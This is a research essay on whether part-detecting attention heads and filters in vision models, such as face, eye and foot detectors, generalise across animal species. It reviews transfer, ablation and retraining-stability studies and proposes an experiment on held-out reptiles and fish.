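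An attention head might also follow faces because of how people photograph animals. People focus on an animal's face and wait until it turns towards the camera, so faces tend to be sharper and more frontal than the rest of the body. An attention head that responds to sharp detail would then follow faces in every species that people like to photograph. Blurring the face until it is less sharp than the flank would test this, as would using pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, where nobody chooses the moment or the focus. Moving the animal to a corner of the frame would not, because the sharp region moves with the face.

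Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, noticed that photographs of cats and dogs are often close-ups that hide the body, while those of horses, cows and birds usually show the whole animal. They suggest this is one reason the torso mattered more to their network for horses and cows than for cats and dogs.

Heavy exposure to animals during training could also produce the result. *I Have Seen Enough* (Novotny, Larlus and Vedaldi, 2016) counts 233 vertebrate classes among ImageNet's 1,000, and more than a hundred classes are dog breeds. With about 1,280 training photographs per class, the vertebrate classes contain about 300,000 photographs. A head could then work like the lookup table described earlier, with a separate entry for each familiar kind of face.

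Only tests on species absent from the training data can rule this out, and the main results on part heads don't come from such tests. Yamamoto and colleagues used new photographs of ImageNet classes. Some CUB birds, such as the indigo bunting, are also ImageNet classes. The birds that Vaze and colleagues call "new" had no labels but were still in the training data.

Finally, the species may be close relatives. A finch and a sparrow have similar beaks, feathers and poses, so a head needs little generality to succeed on both. One check is to plot the head's part enrichment against the distance between the test species and the species used to select the head. Enrichment should decline slowly with distance if the feature is general and steeply if it is narrow.

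### Eye and foot detectors in unfamiliar species

Novotny and colleagues measured such a decline in trained detectors in a convolutional network, not in attention heads. They had annotators mark the eyes and, where the animal had them, the feet in 14,711 photographs of 100 animal classes, then trained a network to locate these parts. They counted a prediction as correct if its distance from a marked point was within 5 percent of the longer side of the animal's bounding box for eyes, or 10 percent for feet.

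First they trained a detector on one class and tested it on another, always with the same number of photographs. They measured the distance between classes in WordNet, a concept hierarchy that ImageNet uses. Training on the nearest class gave scores 20.9 points higher on average than training on the farthest, and did better for 39 of 50 target classes on eyes and 32 of 37 on feet. But training on the nearest class still scored 26.9 points lower than training on the target class itself, so a detector learned from a single species is quite narrow.

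Novotny and colleagues conclude that parts transfer well to most new classes if the training classes are diverse enough. A detector trained on 50 of 100 species scored only 2.2 points lower on the other 50 than one trained on all 100, though the gap for feet was 5.5 points.

The network may have learned a dozen narrow eye detectors, for the eyes of cats, owls, snakes and so on, which together cover most new species, rather than one general eye detector. The experiment's design makes this hard to rule out, because many target classes had a close relative among the source classes. Novotny and colleagues sorted the 100 classes into 50 clusters of related animals, put one class from each cluster in the target set, and used the rest as sources.

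One could distinguish the two possibilities by removing all the cats from the source classes and then testing on cats. The score should fall only a little if the network has one general detector, but much further, towards the level of training on a distant class, if it has many narrow ones. There is some evidence for several narrower detectors. When an automatic procedure chose which photographs to annotate next, it seemed to pick representative classes within groups such as reptiles and felines, which suggests that each group contributed something the others lacked.

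The study also bears on exposure. Before training the detectors, Novotny and colleagues removed every vertebrate class from ImageNet and pretrained the network on what was left. About 3,000 annotated photographs were then enough to bring the eye detector within 2 percent of its best score, and about 2,100 were enough for feet. So a network can learn to find animals' eyes quickly without pretraining on hundreds of thousands of animal pictures. (It had probably still encountered human faces, because people appear in many ImageNet photographs of clothes and musical instruments.)

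However, the network learned what to look for from annotations. As with Ramachandram's bird queries, which located their parts after training on a few marked photographs, the result shows that the features make a broad detector easy to learn, not that one already existed.

The scores also varied widely between species even without transfer. When the detector was trained and tested on the same class, it found 100 percent of owls' eyes but only 38.1 percent of turtles' eyes. A low score on a new species may therefore mean that the part is hard to find in that species, so studies of part heads should compare the score on each species with the best score achievable there.

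### Many narrow filters in AlexNet

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked whether convolutional networks learn part detectors without part labels. Earlier researchers had suggested that they do, mostly after looking at a few pictures of what made a network's filters respond. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, fine-tuned to detect objects and tested its filters on 105 parts from 16 object classes in PASCAL-Part.

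They made the test easier for the filters by cropping the photographs to the object, using pictures from the network's own training set, and learning a correction that shifted and resized each filter's response to fit the part. They also searched for the combination of filters that detected each part best. The score was average precision, which rises when a detector finds more instances of the part and falls when it raises false alarms. They counted a part as having emerged if its best combination scored above 30 out of 100, and only 34 of the 105 parts met that threshold.

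The scores for heads show how far a single filter in the last convolutional layer carried over from one species to another:

| Part | Best single filter | Best combination | Filters in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Cow's head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Horse's head | 16.1 | 27.7 | 22 |

A filter that detected animal heads in general would score reasonably well in every row. None of the layer's 256 filters scored above 16.1 on horses, so this layer has no such filter. Size explains some of the difference, since larger parts generally scored higher (a correlation of 0.7) and a horse's head is small compared with its body. But the cow's score rises by 17 points when 34 filters are combined, which suggests that the layer has many narrow detectors, each covering some appearances of the part.

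Other filters were less narrow, and some that detected car wheels also detected bicycle wheels. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may respond to a more abstract pattern that people are not aware of. A simpler possible explanation is that it responds to the place where an object touches the ground. A photograph of a cat on its back with its paws in the air would test this. The filter generalises across animals and artefacts, but the things it detects are not the same anatomical part.

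Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked two annotators to judge the filters by eye. For each filter and object class, the annotators checked whether the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven of the ten pictures that activated the filter most strongly. On average, 7 percent of the filters passed as part detectors for a given class. The annotators found detectors for 59 of the labelled parts, compared with 34 found using average precision. Looking only at the strongest responses hides misses and false alarms, and published grids of attention maps could overstate the number of part heads for the same reason.

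### Use in one species but not in another

A single ablation is not enough to show that the model uses a head's output, because the model may use a part in one species and ignore it in another. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues switched off each AlexNet filter in turn and measured how much the score of the correct class fell. On average, only 9 of the 256 filters clearly mattered for a given class. Annotators judged 40 percent of these to be part detectors, compared with 7 percent of all filters. Switching off only the filters that mattered lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while switching off all the others lowered it by 28.8.

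The network relied heavily on its part detectors, but on different ones for different classes. For cats, most of the important filters responded to areas of the head. For horses, most responded to the body, including the legs, and very few to the head. An attention head could likewise follow the faces of both animals even if the model uses its output only for cats.

This doesn't contradict Fong and Vedaldi, who compared only eyes and feet and used a different network. A horse's torso could still matter more than its head.

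### Finding the same head in a retrained model

A part head that appears in only one training run may be an accident of that run, so the argument that part heads show general visual features is stronger if the head appears again after retraining. Researchers can't find it in the retrained model by its number, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) proves.

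Experiments with other transformers have had similar results. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) compares two separately trained copies of the language model BERT and finds that heads with similar outputs often have different head numbers. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) lists the specialised heads in two training runs of a video generator. The lists share five layer-and-head positions, compared with 0.82 expected by chance. But all five are in the first layer, and within that layer the overlap is no greater than chance. Specialised heads can therefore recur in the same layer without having the same head numbers.

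Heads have to be matched by behaviour instead. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, do this for small language models. They run the same texts through two separately trained copies and compare the attention weights of head $h$ in copy $m$ with those of every head in the same layer of copy $n$. The best match counts, and the stability of $h$ is its average over the other copies:

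$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\; \max_{h'} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \cos\bigl(A_h^{m}(p),\, A_{h'}^{n}(p)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the number of copies, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of texts and $A_h^m(p)$ contains the head's attention weights on text $p$. The cosine is 1 when the weights are in identical proportions. In a model with eight layers, heads in the middle layers were the least stable, with average stability falling from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. If vision transformers behave similarly, part heads may also be less stable, because Yamamoto and colleagues looked for face heads in the middle and later layers.

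The method would need two corrections to work with photographs instead of texts. Researchers should first subtract each head's average map, because a shared bias toward the middle of the frame, like the one Nozawa and colleagues found, would make unrelated heads look alike. They should also compare the best match's score with the score they get after shuffling the order of the photographs for one of the models.

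Heads with matching maps may still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a stricter criterion for features in DINOv2. It pairs features from separately trained autoencoders and checks whether removing either one has the same effect on the output. The share of pairs that pass rises from layer 6 to layer 11. It is still unknown whether matched features represent the same part in both autoencoders, because answering that would require denser part annotations. The same test could be applied to heads.

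There is little evidence from retrained vision transformers. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) compares three models, each trained from a different random start under a strict limit on the information that attention can carry. The heads that remained active matched closely across the three models. There were few strong matches between two models with looser limits, one with 4 active heads and one with 14, so the similarity may not extend to ordinary models. Yamamoto and colleagues, whose face group is described earlier, also in effect matched heads by behaviour, but no study seems to have used labelled parts to match heads across retrained models.

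Fine-tuning the same model several times is a weaker test. Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning as a Lens*, repeatedly fine-tuned DINOv2 while reducing it to its 24 most useful heads. All runs kept the same 18 of the small model's 72 heads and the same 20 of the base-size model's 144. When they trained the reduced models to imitate the original, all runs agreed on 14 heads in the small model and 2 in the base-size model. Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, reports from example maps that the same three heads looked like edge detectors after fine-tuning for two different tasks. Heads can be compared by number across the runs in each study because every run started from the same pretrained model. The results suggest that roles can survive fine-tuning, but they don't show that the same roles would arise again from a new random start.

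Shared part features may be easier to find outside attention heads. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) matches single units across several vision models, including a DINO vision transformer, MAE and convolutional networks. It compares units using pictures from an image generator and keeps pairs that are among each other's five closest matches. It typically finds about 50 shared concepts, including noses and ears. In one demonstration, a generator that could produce only cats was given the matched units' responses to a photograph of a dog, and it produced a cat in the same pose. Sketches and cartoons also worked as inputs.

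This is suggestive evidence for features that dogs and cats share and that don't depend on photographic detail. But the evidence consists of example pictures, and units that respond to outlines could account for much of the pose. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), a broader comparison, finds that many interpretable dimensions recur across 162 models, but the agreement is far from complete.

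### A decisive experiment

One experiment could test most of the argument. Yamamoto and colleagues trained 36 small vision transformers for a single study, so training six for this experiment would be feasible.

1. Remove all reptiles and fish from ImageNet, including any in the background of other photographs, and train six small DINO models from different random starts.
2. In each model, use half of the mammal and bird classes to select the attention head that most prefers faces to the rest of the animal. Fix its layer and number, and confirm the preference on the other half.
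3. Score that head on reptiles and fish, species by species, in photographs and in drawings.
4. Edit the photographs by covering, blurring or moving parts.
5. Disable the head and measure what the model loses.

The edits and drawings would separate a feature for faces from the simpler cues:

| Test image | Head that follows faces | Head that follows dark spots | Head that follows sharp detail |
|---|---|---|---|
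| Eyes painted over | Face | Nostril or a marking | Face |
| Black button on the flank | Face | Eyes and button | Mostly face |
| Face blurred, flank sharp | Face | Eyes, if still dark | Flank |
| Line drawing without eyes | Face | No clear preference | Densest lines |

Editing an image can itself attract attention by creating unusual edges, so each edit needs a control edit of the same size elsewhere on the animal. Moving a lizard's face to its flank and covering the original place with scales would test whether an attention head recognises the look of a face or relies on the layout of the body. In the first case it should attend to the flank, and in the second it should still attend to the end of the neck. These are different features, though either could work across species.

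For the ablation, one could train simple classifiers on the final [CLS] vector to recognise a property of the face, such as whether the mouth is open, and a property of another part, such as whether the tail is curled. One would then mean-ablate the head and recompute the later layers. Suppose accuracy falls from 80 to 68 percent for mouths and from 78 to 76 percent for tails. By this measure, the head matters six times as much for the face as for the tail. Disabling random heads in the same layer should not produce this difference. If disabling the chosen head has no effect, the test should be repeated with all face-following heads disabled together, because they may compensate for one another.

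A head that passed on reptiles and fish in all six models would be strong evidence for a feature that is general across body plans. If it passed on mammals and birds but failed on reptiles and fish, the feature would be narrower, or the head would depend on several features learned from familiar animals. Some of the six models might also have a single face head while others spread the same function over several heads. If all six could still recognise an open mouth in a lizard, training would regularly produce the general feature, and the part head would be only one way a model can use it.
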